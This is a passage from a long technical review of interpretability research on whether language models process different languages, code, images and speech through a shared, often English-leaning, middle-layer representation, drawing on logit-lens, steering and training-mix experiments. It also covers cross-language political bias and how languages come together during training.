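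The second test used function arguments, the values a program passes to a function. Python's range function, for example, counts from one number up to another. Wu and colleagues call its arguments "start" and "end" (the second is named "stop" in Python), but programmers normally write only the values, as in "range(0, 10)". For 540 arguments, the early and middle hidden states were closer to the argument's name than to the value that followed. Some of these functions were defined earlier in the same program, where the model could have read the names.

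The intervention is more convincing. "range(10)" and "range(0, 10)" do the same thing, since Python starts from 0 by default. Wu and colleagues took 159 calls of the short form, subtracted the unembedding of "end" from that of "start", and added the result at the opening bracket in layer 17. Llama-2 then wrote the long form in up to 67 percent of cases. The added vector favours the word "start", but the model wrote 0, so the vector didn't simply make the model output the word it favours. The result covers only one function in one model. Llama-3 usually writes the long form anyway, so the intervention had little to change.

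It is also unclear whether "start" counts as English here, because it is Python's own name for the argument. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined this overlap in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*. They had CodeLlama-7B and Llama-3.1-8B translate programs between seven programming languages, in all 42 directions, and sorted the logit lens tokens into English words and programming keywords. English words led in the second half of the layers, before the correct token took over, but many, such as "if", "while" and "return", are also keywords. In CodeLlama, the proportion of English words that were also keywords rose in later layers.

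Kargaran and colleagues also ran the test of sharing that Wu and colleagues lacked, but only between programming languages. They measured how often a snippet was closer to its translation than to any other snippet. This proportion rose through most of the network and reached about 90 percent just before the last layer, whereas translations between English and Chinese stood out most in the middle layers. The programs also had the same variable names and mostly the same comments in every language, so a model could match many of them without representing what the code does. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), by contrast, places a shared stage in the middle layers of code models, and it also reports some neurons specialised for single programming languages.

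### Who did what to whom

Linguists write the meaning of a sentence in a formal notation that labels the role of each participant. In "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", Eleanor is the agent, Evelyn the recipient and the cake the theme. Wu and colleagues compared a language model's representations of sentences with its representations of these formal structures and found that matching pairs were more similar than mismatched ones.

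A sentence and its structure contain many of the same words, so the researchers added a stricter control. In 2,233 cases they swapped the two names in the structure, making Evelyn the seller, which changed the meaning but not the words. The sentence was still closer to the correct structure, even after they shuffled the order of the structure's parts. BLOOM did little better than chance. For the other models, this is some of the paper's best evidence of sharing, because a match here required the hidden states to reflect who sold and who bought, while the English–Chinese news sentences could have matched on topic alone. However, the notation consists largely of English words, so it is much closer to English than a picture is.

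The evidence on individual roles is less clear. Wu and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the words "agent", "recipient" and "theme" just before a name. In Llama-3, "agent" nearly always came first, whatever the correct role was, so they subtracted each word's average probability. For example, if "agent" averages 6 percent and "recipient" 1 percent, then scores of 5 and 2 percent before a name favor "recipient", because it is above its average and "agent" is below. Measured this way, the correct role came first for all three roles in Llama-3. Llama-2 did not show this pattern. Wu and colleagues did not run an intervention, because the text before a name usually allows only one role.

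### Pictures and recordings

For images, Wu and colleagues tested LLaVA-7B, which adds vision to an existing text model, and Chameleon-7B, which its developers trained on images and text from the start. In a test with 1,000 photographs, both models' hidden states for a photograph were more similar to those for its own caption than to those for another caption.

They also applied the logit lens to single image patches. When LLaVA received a plain red, green, blue or black image, the colour's name was the nearest vocabulary token for more than 20 percent of patches at the best layer. That is far above chance with tens of thousands of tokens, though most patches were nearest to another token. The prompt asked about the colour before it showed the image, which may have raised the percentage. In photographs, LLaVA's patches were also much closer to the name of the object they showed than to that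 of another object. In Chameleon, this held at only one layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Wu and colleagues steered Chameleon using images with two colours. They replaced the hidden states for one colour with the unembedding of a third colour's name minus that of the original, then asked the model which two colours the image contained. The model had to name both the new colour and the unchanged one, since an intervention that biased the whole answer would affect both. It did so in over 80 percent of 48 cases at the best layer. Chameleon-7B could not answer harder questions, such as which country's flag has these colours, even without an intervention.

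For sound, the researchers used SALMONN, a text model extended to take audio input, and ten-second clips with labels such as "duck quacking". The model's representations of clips were closer to those of their own labels than to those of other labels, and the words of the right label had higher probability under the logit lens. The researchers then played 1,000 animal sounds and asked the model whether the animal was a mammal. At layer 13, they added the unembedding of another animal's name and subtracted that of the actual animal's name. Replacing a mammal with a non-mammal made "Yes" less likely, and the reverse made it more likely.

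This is the best control against planting. The added word might be "duck", but the answer is "Yes" or "No", so the model has to use its information about ducks. The table gives the best result for each data type across several strengths or layers.

| Data type | English words used | Change that counted as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | "two" and "three" | 2+1 in place of 3 | over 90% of 846 sums |
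| Code | "start" and "end" | range(0, end) in place of range(end) | 67% of 159 calls |
| Images | two colour names | new colour and the untouched colour both named | over 80% of 48 cases |
| Sound | two animal names | probability of "Yes" shifts as intended | shift in both directions, 1,000 sounds |

The image and sound results could also arise if the model treats the vector for "duck", inserted in the middle of a recording, like a written word. Wu and colleagues considered a version of this objection for images and replied that Chameleon never receives half an image in training, and that their replacement repeats one fixed vector at every patch and layer, unlike normal text. But the intervention shows only that later layers can use an English word in place of an image or a sound, not that the model had encoded the original red patch or barking dog in the same way. The evidence for that comes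 from the similarity measurements, which are weak for Chameleon's patches.

### Vision added to a text model

LLaVA and SALMONN start from a finished text model. To add vision, developers typically take a separate image encoder and train a small connector that turns its output into vectors for the text model. Training rewards the connector when the text model produces the right words. The connector therefore has to produce vectors that a text model can already use, and some closeness to text is part of the design. (Vision and text models can also end up with similarly structured spaces when trained separately.)

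But the design does not guarantee that a patch will decode to a word. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) calls it surprising that the logit lens works on images. A text model learns to move each hidden state toward the next word, but an image patch has no next word to predict.

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) studied this design with nine combinations of three text models and three image encoders. They trained only the connector, so the text model's own space could not change. They compared patches with the hidden states of words in about three million picture captions, rather than with the unembedding. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five nearest words fitted the patch or the image. Across these nine models and six existing ones, it judged 68 percent of patches interpretable with this method, compared with 24 percent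 with the logit lens.

One of the encoders, DINOv2, was trained on images without any text, and its patches were about as interpretable as those from the other encoders. The match with language therefore does not depend on an encoder that has already seen captions. Another unexpected result was that patches in the first layers were closest to text states from later layers, often layers 8 to 16. Image vectors seem to enter the model in a form that written words reach only after several layers of processing. This fits the idea of a middle-layer space for meaning and helps explain why the logit lens misses so much.

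The gap between 68 and 24 percent probably overstates the advantage. Krojer and colleagues' method can return only words from picture captions, which are likely to fit something in a picture, while the logit lens can return any token, including punctuation. Two larger models, with 32 and 34 billion parameters, reached only 33 to 35 percent. The researchers also did not test whether the matches affect the model's answers. Because all the comparison texts were captions, the result supports the claim that the space is shared but cannot show whether it leans toward a particular language.

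Other work also shows that the logit lens decodes images unevenly. According to *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), patches in late layers often decode to commas and words like "a" and "in". After the researchers removed a direction common to text, the same patches decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". In examples from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), patches showing a hat decoded correctly in the earliest layers, but patches showing a plate decoded correctly only from the middle layers on. *Through the LENS* (2026) found that the depth at which images and text come together depends on the model. In LLaVA they come together gradually and late. In Qwen3-VL they come together early, partly separate, and then recombine.

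### Images and text from the start

If a shared space arises because it saves capacity, it should also appear in models that learn images and text together from scratch. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) examined two such models, Chameleon and Emu3, using 10,000 photographs and captions. In Chameleon, the median cosine similarity between image and text states stayed below 0.10 at every layer. In Emu3 it fell from about 0.2 to 0, while in LLaVA it rose from 0.2 to 0.5. Clusters of nearby states in Chameleon and Emu3 each contained only images or only text, but LLaVA's late layers had mixed clusters.

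This does not contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that Chameleon's states for an image are more similar to those for its matching caption than to those for other captions, since Inequality 1 can hold even if images and text form separate clusters.

Serra and colleagues then looked for where the text gets its information about the image. A special marker follows each image in the input. They blocked the later text's access either to this marker or to the image patches. The table shows scores for answering questions about images and writing captions.

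| Model | Task | Unchanged | Marker blocked | Patches blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, much of the image information that reaches the text passes through that one marker. In about 90 percent of cases in Chameleon and 75 percent in Emu3, copying the marker's state from a picture of one animal to a picture of another changed which of the two animals the model favoured. It had no effect in LLaVA. This may explain Wu and colleagues' mixed results for Chameleon, since a whole image can match its caption through a position that summarises it, even if the individual patches do not resemble words.

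Janus and VILA-U can generate images, as Chameleon can, but they are built on text models, and their image and text states mix in late layers as LLaVA's do. The ability to generate images is therefore not enough to keep image and text states apart. The mixing could come from either the text model or the image encoder, because Janus and VILA-U also use encoders trained to match images with text, whereas Chameleon's encoder captures local visual detail.

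### Speech passes through written words

Wu and colleagues did not test Inequality 2 for sound, but some newer speech models have the tokens it requires, each representing a short stretch of sound. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) examines whether such models process speech by way of written words. Its models were trained on sequences that switch between speech and text mid-sentence.

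In a three-billion-parameter model based on Llama-3.2, the logit lens gave most of the probability to speech tokens in layers 0 to 2, to text tokens from there to about layer 25, and to speech tokens again in the final layers. For 62 percent of spoken words, the written form was among the ten most probable tokens at some layer and some point in the word. Control words of similar frequency appeared there much less often. In recordings of natural speech, the figure for spoken words was 72 percent. After the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the lens showed "London", which was not in the prompt.

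This is the closest parallel in sound to the English stage in Llama-2, with written text in the role of English. Training neither required nor rewarded transcription, but it did affect how often transcription appeared. The next table shows the share of spoken words recovered in versions that Sternberg and colleagues trained themselves.

| Starting point | Training data | Words recovered |
|---|---|---|
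| Text model | one third mixed speech and text | 48.8% |
| Text model | two thirds mixed | 49.1% |
| Text model | five sixths mixed | 2.7% |
| Text model | speech and text, never mixed | 3.8% |
| Text model | speech only | 0.2% |
| Random weights | one third mixed | 2.2% |

The written stage appeared only when the model started from a text model and trained on a moderate amount of mixed data. A shared vocabulary for speech and text was not enough. As with Chameleon, a model that did not start from a text model did not develop the pattern the hypothesis predicts.

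The middle layers also contained something closer to a transcript than to a pure concept. The lens sometimes showed "why" partway through "white", and "line" for "lime". These words sound alike but mean different things. A space organised only by meaning would not confuse them, so the literal-translation account fits better here than it does for languages. Models that transcribed more also tended to have better factual knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.70), but Sternberg and colleagues did not intervene to test whether one causes the other.

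### Similar states, different answers

If a model computes its answers from a shared space, the same question should get the same answer whether it is spoken or written. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that four speech models all did worse on spoken questions. On a set of reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 72.7 percent correctly when they were written and 59.9 percent when they were spoken. Most of the gap came from puzzles about who is telling the truth, where its accuracy fell from 89.6 to 52.0 percent.

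In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, spoken and written versions of the same question had similar representations in the middle layers. In Qwen2-Audio, the representations were not very similar. To see where the answers diverged, Hsu and colleagues tracked how far the correct answer was ahead of competing answers in Qwen2.5-Omni. When the model answered a question correctly in only one form, speech or writing, the correct answer had a larger lead in that form in the last six of 28 layers. So later layers may use similar middle-layer representations differently.

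Alignment still seems to matter. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) reports that the more similar a model's spoken and written representations are, the smaller the difference between its performance on speech and on text, and that improving the match between individual words and sounds can raise accuracy on speech. But when Hsu and colleagues tried a crude correction, shifting and rescaling the speech states at the input to match the average and spread of the text states, accuracy on the reasoning problems fell from 62.3 to 46.8 percent.

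In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three vision-language models five tasks, each in a visual and a written form, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list. They then found the attention heads and neurons that mattered for each form. On average, the two forms shared only 18 percent of these components. The overlap was almost zero where the model processed the picture or list, and 38 percent at the position where it produced the answer.

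Different components can perform the same function. The image and text circuits worked nearly as well as before when the researchers swapped the components that process the question, or those that produce the answer, between them. Swapping the components that process the picture or list reduced performance to the level of random components. The models therefore process the two inputs similarly only after a stage specific to each.

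That stage lasts a long time. The image states became more similar to the text states with depth, but much of the increase came after the model had passed the information on to later positions. Nikankin and colleagues copied image states from later layers back into earlier ones to make the text-like version available sooner. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about a third of the gap with text. Doing the same to text inputs usually helped less, which suggests that the gain did not come only from extra processing. The team chose the best pair of layers for each case, and a good part of the average comes from one result, a gain of 17.8 points for Pixtral on judging the mood of a scene. Even so, this is direct evidence for the use claim in images, because the models answered better when the image reached a text-like form early enough for the rest of the network to use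 it.

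## Comparing models with different training mixes: which language becomes the anchor

If the middle layers of Llama-2 favor English because most of the training text was English, those of a model trained mostly on Chinese should favor Chinese. A model trained on an even mix should favor no language, or several. Researchers have mostly tested this on finished models from different developers.

### Chinese, balanced and multilingual models

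The clearest reversal is in Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese. In the model's middle layers, Wu and colleagues found that the logit lens gave Chinese tokens higher probability than English ones, even when the input was English. English's lead in Llama-2 is therefore unlikely to come from a property of English itself or from a logit lens bias towards the Latin alphabet.

An anchor can also change after the original training. The developers of Chinese Llama added Chinese tokens to the vocabulary of an English-dominated Llama model and continued training it on Chinese text and instructions. Zhao and colleagues found that Chinese was then the most common language in the middle layers, even for prompts in other languages. The larger vocabulary may have contributed, since it gives the lens more Chinese tokens to show. Zhao and colleagues also note that such intensive training can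 make a model worse at languages other than Chinese.

BLOOM also fits the account, since its training mix is fairly balanced and its languages share representations without any one clearly leading. However, the logit lens has problems on this model, and Wu and colleagues describe BLOOM as arguably the weakest of their models, with an older design and less training data. It could therefore lack an anchor because it is a weaker model rather than because its training mix is balanced.

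BLOOM may also share fewer neurons across languages. Zhao and colleagues studied BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM fine-tuned to follow instructions, and found much less overlap between the neurons important for different languages than in Vicuna and Mistral, though their main text describes the three models' patterns as similar. Different neurons can produce similar hidden states, so this doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' finding.

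The logit lens counts in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* show what share of each model's Mandarin words had an English stage. The table compares this share with the number of training languages the paper lists for each model.

| Model | Training languages | Mandarin words with an English stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
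| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

The order fits the training-mix account perfectly, but with only four models this could be a coincidence. Schut and colleagues point out that the mix does not explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama-3.1 in French and German, which are major training languages for both. They suggest that smaller models rely more on English because they have less room for separate representations. Size does not explain the order well either, because Aya-23 is half as large as Llama-3.1 but used English least.

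Comparing languages within one model avoids such differences. Llama-3.1 routed 57 percent of its French words and 58 percent of its German words through English, but only 51 percent of its Dutch words, even though Dutch is not one of its eight main languages. So a language with more training data is not necessarily routed through English less often.

The latent language of the highly multilingual Apertus-8B is harder to identify because it depends on the probe. The two kinds of probe that Bayazit and colleagues compared seldom picked the same leading language.

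### Two latent languages in Japanese models

*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models that each have 13 billion parameters and 40 layers but were trained on very different amounts of Japanese. Llama-2's training data contained almost none. Swallow is Llama-2 trained further on 100 billion tokens, 90 percent of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese.

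The tasks were translation, repetition and cloze, as in Wendler and colleagues' study, with 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. Because many of the words consist of several tokens, Zhong and colleagues fed the tokens in one at a time and multiplied the probabilities that the logit lens gave at a layer:

probability of a word = probability of its first token × probability of its second token after the first × …

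The table shows which language led in the middle layers before the model produced its answer.

| Model | Answer in Japanese | Answer in Chinese | Answer in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | English | English | English |
| Swallow | English and Japanese | mostly English, some Japanese | mostly English, some Japanese |
| LLM-jp | mostly Japanese | mostly Japanese | mostly English |

The language mix late in training seems to matter more than each language's overall share. Over both stages of its training, Swallow processed about 1.8 trillion tokens of English and 92 billion of Japanese. Japanese made up only about 4 percent of the total, yet it was clearly visible in the middle layers.

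In LLM-jp, the leading language depended on the language of the answer. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model with two latent languages relies more on the one closer to the output language. The exception was Swallow's translation between French and Chinese, where Japanese was more probable for French answers than for Chinese ones. Zhong and colleagues suspect that Swallow's training text contained French–Chinese word pairs, but could not verify this.

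Some of the preference for Japanese that precedes Chinese answers may come from the characters the two languages share. The researchers chose words that differ between the languages, but their example, "principle", is 原则 in Chinese and 原則 in Japanese, which share their first character. If a tokenizer splits the words after that character, a state that favours the Chinese word also favours the first token of the Japanese one.

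However, when two languages have equal shares of the training data, as in models like LLM-jp, neither is dominant, and similarity to the output language may decide which one becomes the anchor. Similarity also mattered more than the amount of data for most of the grammatical hubs that Boguraev and colleagues studied.

Zhong and colleagues also examined how Swallow gets from an English word to a Japanese one. They subtracted the hidden states at layer 26 from those at layer 40 and averaged the difference over 30 words. Adding this average to a layer-26 state changed its top tokens from English to Japanese. A single vector could thus switch the language without translating each word separately, which fits a shared concept better than literal translation.

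Training data also seem to affect which language works best for written reasoning. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) tested models on school mathematics problems in 11 languages, prompting them to write out the steps in one chosen language. A newer LLM-jp model averaged 49.2 percent when it reasoned in Japanese, 43.7 in English and 38.6 in Chinese. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did as well or better in Chinese as in English. Wu and colleagues had cited English's usual advantage in such tests as support for their hypothesis. These results suggest that the advantage belongs to whichever language is common in the training data, but they concern written steps, not hidden states.

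### Varying the share of English

None of these comparisons isolates the training mix. Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp are the same size, but their vocabularies have 32,000, 43,176 and 96,867 tokens respectively. Llama-2 has no single token for many Japanese characters and builds them from several tokens. Multiplying the probabilities of these tokens can make a Japanese word look improbable even when the hidden state favours it. LLM-jp was also trained on less than a sixth as much text as Llama-2. BLOOM and Llama-3 differ even more, including in age, design and quality. Separating the effect of the mix from that of the tokenizer requires training models that differ in only one of them.

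Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained such a series to study performance rather than anchors. The models had 1.1 or 3 billion parameters, used the same tokenizer, and were trained on text in 30 languages, with an English share ranging from 0 to 100 percent.

Raising the share of English in the training mix normally also reduces the amount of text in other languages. The researchers separated these effects with two budgets. Under the fixed total budget, every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so more English meant less of the other languages. Under the fixed multilingual budget, every model trained on 90 billion tokens in other languages, plus the English tokens.

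| English share | Fixed total: English and other tokens | Fixed multilingual: English and other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 and 90 billion | 10 and 90 billion |
| 40% | 40 and 60 billion | 60 and 90 billion |
| 60% | 60 and 40 billion | 135 and 90 billion |

They measured how badly each model predicted unseen text. Under the fixed total budget, predictions in the other languages stayed about equally good up to roughly 40 percent English and then got worse. Under the fixed multilingual budget, they hardly changed even at 60 percent. A strong majority of English therefore does not seem to harm the other languages unless it replaces some of their text.

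Foroutan and colleagues also asked which language works best as a pivot, meaning a language with a lot of training text that improves the model's results in languages with less. Such an improvement doesn't show whether the model translates through the pivot. For Slavic languages and others written in Cyrillic, English and Russian worked about equally well when the pivot made up at most half of the text. At 60 percent or more, which left little text for the other languages, Russian was slightly better. Using both as pivots worked best.

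English can therefore help a model learn Ukrainian or Kazakh without being closely related to either. But a language can help a model learn other languages even if its words are not the closest to the middle-layer states, and Foroutan and colleagues did not examine hidden states. Applying the logit lens to their models would test the training-mix account much better than comparing BLOOM with Llama.

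### Why a majority language might become the anchor

One possible reason lies in how training adjusts the unembedding matrix. In the simplest form of training, each prediction changes a token's row by

learning rate × (1 − *p*) × hidden state, if the token comes next

−learning rate × *p* × hidden state, if it does not

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token. A row therefore moves toward a hidden state only when its own token comes next. In Llama-2's training text, "flower" presumably came next far more often than 花, so its row had many more chances to align with states that represent flowers.

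Frequency would matter even if both rows were equally well adjusted. Suppose a hidden state contains the concept of a flower but no information about the language. The best prediction of the next word then depends on how common each language is. Llama-2's training text contained about 690 times as much English as Chinese. If flowers come up equally often in both, "flower" should be about 690 times as probable as 花, so the score for "flower" must be higher by ln 690, or about 6.5. On this view, the English word in the middle layers is a default guess that later layers correct once they add the language.

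But training rewards only the last layer's predictions, so nothing directly requires a middle-layer state to contain a good guess. The frequency argument also doesn't explain why the prompt's language affects the token scores so late, when a Chinese prompt makes the language obvious from the start.

Another possible reason is that reuse saves capacity. A model that stored 1,000 facts separately in ten languages would need 10,000 entries. With shared storage, it would need 1,000 entries and a way to convert each language into and out of the shared space. Because most updates to the model's layers come from English text, the easiest way for it to improve at Thai may be to convert Thai words into states those layers can already process. Artetxe and colleagues showed that this is possible by freezing layers trained only on English and reusing them for other languages.

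Foroutan and colleagues' results are consistent with added languages reusing the model's existing representations and needing little extra capacity. With English fixed at 40 billion tokens, increasing the number of other languages from 25 to 400 left the 3B model's English prediction loss at 2.678. However, the added languages had little text, and when the researchers gave rarer languages a larger share of the training data, the loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707.

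None of the experiments above measured how either mechanism affects the anchor, but the two lead to different predictions. If frequency is decisive, English should have little or no lead for concepts that the training text mentions more often in Chinese. If reuse is decisive, a model that learns English first should keep its English anchor even after a lot of training in another language. The evidence on this second prediction is mixed, since English and Japanese both appeared in Swallow but Chinese took over in Chinese Llama. Foroutan and colleagues trained some models on English alone for the first quarter of training and found that this changed the course of learning but not the final loss in the other languages. They did not look for an anchor either.

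### Whether an English anchor brings English views

Wendler and colleagues conjectured that a model might take on biases from its dominant language through the shared space. Wu and colleagues added that, in an extreme case, this could force the same ideology on every language.

Zhong and colleagues looked for something similar using factual questions whose answers depend on the country. They asked the models in Japanese which month the school year starts in Japan. The answer is April, but the middle layers of Llama-2 favoured September, when American schools start, and April appeared only in later layers. The wrong answer appeared at only one layer in Swallow and did not appear in LLM-jp.

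This example is suggestive, but September may be the more common answer in text about schools. Asking the same question about Japan in English would help separate the effect of the anchor language from that of the subject. Llama-2 also still answered April, so a bias in the middle layers need not reach the output.

If an English anchor fixed a model's political views, those views should be much the same in every language. Evidence from generated text mostly contradicts this. In *Clash of Languages*, Wang (2026) had 11 models from five countries write about 14 social and political topics in 16 languages, which produced roughly 74,000 passages, or about 30 for each combination of model, language and topic.

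For each combination of model and prompt language, Wang measured where neutral passages fell between passages for and against a position. Wang trained a classifier to separate the two sides using embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages, and then used it to score the neutral passages. If passages against a policy score about −1 and passages for it score about 1, a supposedly neutral passage that scores 0.3 leans toward the policy. Prompt language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in the neutral passages' scores as the choice of model did.

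Each model's pattern across languages and topics also resembled the average of the other ten, with a mean correlation of 0.61. The models may have learned similar associations from the text available in each language. But part of the similarity could come from a quirk in a translated prompt, or in how the embeddings represent a language, since either would affect all the models alike.

Other researchers have found smaller or less uniform effects. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) reports only marginal differences when prompts about rival countries were in Russian, French or Chinese instead of English. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral Large's position shifted reliably between languages under neutral prompts, but Qwen-2.5's did not. When Qwen-2.5 answered as a supporter of each of five Argentine political camps, its position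 shifted between languages for four of them. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers seven models and 14 languages, found that larger models leaned further toward libertarian-left positions.

The effect of prompt language also depends on the topic. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) compared American and Chinese models on 60 political issues in English and Chinese. Prompt language had the larger effect on issues concerning China, especially sovereignty and human rights, while the developers' country was the better predictor on American governance and foreign policy.

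A model can have a shared space and still give different answers in different languages. The hidden state also contains information about the input language, which later layers could use to produce a different view of the same subject. The results count against the extreme case that Wu and colleagues describe, but a weaker influence of English could remain in every language. Wang found such a common slant in a separate test of even-handedness. Of the paired passages for and against a position, 14.5 percent were lopsided, mainly on gender, immigration and climate change, and all the models leaned in the same direction.

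However, a common slant could come from post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, rather than from the anchor. In *It's the humans, not the data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven models before and after post-training and concluded that geopolitical bias originates in this stage and that the prompt language amplifies it. If so, models could have the same bias or different ones whether or not they share an anchor.

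A more direct test would compare an English-anchored and a Chinese-anchored model, both before post-training, in a third language such as Thai. If the anchor carries political views, the English-anchored model's Thai answers should lean toward views common in English text, and the Chinese-anchored model's toward views common in Chinese text. Wang's finding that the choice of model matters relatively little makes a large effect less likely, but only if the 11 models have different anchors. Although they come from five countries, they could all still lean toward English in their middle layers.

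## Controlled training and checkpoints: when and why languages come together

To learn when and why a model's languages come together, researchers study checkpoints from different points in its training, or they train small models and vary one cause at a time. Comparisons of finished models don't show either. Checkpoints of the best multilingual models are scarce, as *When Meanings Meet* points out, so much of this work uses older or smaller models.

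### Alignment over the course of training

Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, retrained the smaller version of XLM-R and saved 39 checkpoints over 1.5 million steps. At each checkpoint they trained simple classifiers on the last layer's hidden states, then tested them in the same language and in others. When tested in the same language, classifiers that find which words in a sentence are grammatically linked reached 98 percent of their best score by step 20,000 in every language. Transfer of this skill to another language took 115,000 steps on average, and transfer on XNLI took 274,000. The timing varied so much between language pairs that XLM-R's languages did not merge at any single moment. The location of the knowledge also changed late in training, as the last layer got worse at many tasks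 while lower layers often kept improving.

BLOOM, a generative model like Llama, changed similarly during training. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) trained a classifier to identify the input language from BLOOM-560M's hidden states. When BLOOM had trained for 1,000 steps, the classifier did well at every layer. After 400,000 steps, its accuracy had fallen to 57 percent at the first layer. Across the later layers, accuracy rose until layer 5, fell again until layer 14, and then recovered toward the output.

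They also took 200 concepts, such as "house" and "earthquake", and scored how well each neuron's activation predicted that a sentence contained the concept, separately for each language. Early in training, a neuron's scores in different languages were only weakly related. By step 400,000 the scores matched much more closely, especially among languages with the same script, and the shared concept neurons were concentrated in the middle layers. When the researchers manipulated neurons found with Spanish text, the model produced coherent English text instead of Spanish. This supports the use claim, because neurons found in one language affected output in another.

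Alignment between languages dropped sharply at some BLOOM checkpoints, probably because the models were damaged in general. In *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024) identified the 50 entries of BLOOM's hidden state that best encode a grammatical feature in each language, and counted how many of them two languages share. This overlap fell to almost nothing at step 600,000 in the 560-million-parameter model, and at step 400,000 in the 1.1-billion-parameter model, where it later recovered. Transfer to other languages dropped to roughly chance level at the same checkpoints. The models also got worse in English, which would not be expected if the languages had only drifted apart. Wang and colleagues mention an error in saving the checkpoints as a possible cause, and Riemenschneider and Frank excluded four BLOOM checkpoints that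 appeared to be corrupted.

Riemenschneider and Frank explain the shift toward shared neurons as compression. In their account, a model first memorises each language separately, then runs short of capacity and merges what it can. If limited capacity were the whole explanation, adding languages should increase sharing and adding parameters should reduce it. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) found roughly the opposite in models that read text as images instead of tokens. When they went from four languages to 16, keeping the amount of text per language the same, the original four became less well aligned in the last layer. A model with 307 million parameters aligned them better than one with 86 million in the intermediate layers, though not in the last one. Pixel models may be a special case because scripts differ so much visually.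 Still, the result suggests that a model also needs capacity to build a shared representation.

### Synthetic languages and two causes of separation

Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, give a more specific account of why models sometimes represent languages separately. They trained transformers with about two million parameters on the births and deaths of invented people, described in two artificial languages. Each language is a set of sentence templates made of random tokens, with slots for a name and for a city or year. The languages share no template tokens, but names, cities and years are spelled the same in both. The training text includes some events in both languages and others in only one, and the researchers tested whether the model could complete the latter in the other language.

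Luke Dunn, for example, was born in Edmonton in 1917, and the training text states this only in the second language, in sentences such as "Luke Dunn hat Aust meet V from Wh Edmonton". The test prompt is in the first language, "1922 cel 117 Luke Dunn top Barcel", and the model should continue it with "Edmonton". The training text includes this template with other people's names. It also states in both languages that Aaliyah Anderson was born in Sheffield, which is a clue that the two templates mean the same thing. A second prompt tests Dunn's birth year in the same way.

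One of the models answered questions about years and cities perfectly in the language in which it had learned the facts. In such cross-language tests, it still always gave the right year, but not always the right city.

Blum and colleagues attribute such failures to two properties of the training data. Informativeness is how well the language of a sentence predicts the answer, and it is high if, for example, most people in the Spanish text were born in Spanish cities. Extractability is how easily the model can recognise the language, which is trivial for Greek because of its alphabet. When both are high, identifying the language improves the model's guesses before it has learned any individual fact. The model therefore learns to separate the languages first, then learns each fact in a form tied to one of them. When either is low, separating the languages helps less, and the model is more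 likely to form one representation for both.

How informative the language is may explain the difference between years and cities. A sample dataset has about 1,000 people, 20 birth years and 100 cities, so an average year has 50 births and an average city has ten. If each birth is randomly assigned to one of the two languages, a city will often have seven births in one language and three in the other. The same proportion for a year, 35 to 15, is very unlikely, so the language is a better clue to the city than to the year.

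To test informativeness directly, the researchers added the same new events to a dataset in two ways. In the balanced version, they wrote each event in the language where its city or year was rarer. In the imbalanced version, they used the language where that city or year was already more common. Transfer was consistently worst in the imbalanced version. Balancing improved transfer even when no fact appeared in both languages, so translations are not necessary for transfer. On this account, translations help partly because they make the language less informative.

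To test the effect of extractability, or how easily a model can tell which language it is reading, Blum and colleagues switched from whole-word tokens to single characters. They compared training text entirely in lower case with text where the second language's templates were in capitals, which makes the language obvious from almost any letter. With the same share of facts in both languages, the lower-case models transferred facts better.

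They also measured how unified a model's representations are:

unification score = average over facts of (similarity across languages ÷ similarity within a language)

Both similarities compare hidden states for the same fact, taken just before the answer. If two sentences about Dunn's birth in one language have a similarity of 0.8, and two in different languages have 0.4, the score is 0.5. Across training runs, the score correlated at 0.97 with accuracy on facts learned in the other language. An untrained network also scores about 1, because its states hardly differ, so the score is meaningful only once a model knows the facts. Models that later failed to transfer went through an early phase when they grouped their hidden states by language rather than by fact. Training them for ten times as long did not improve their transfer.

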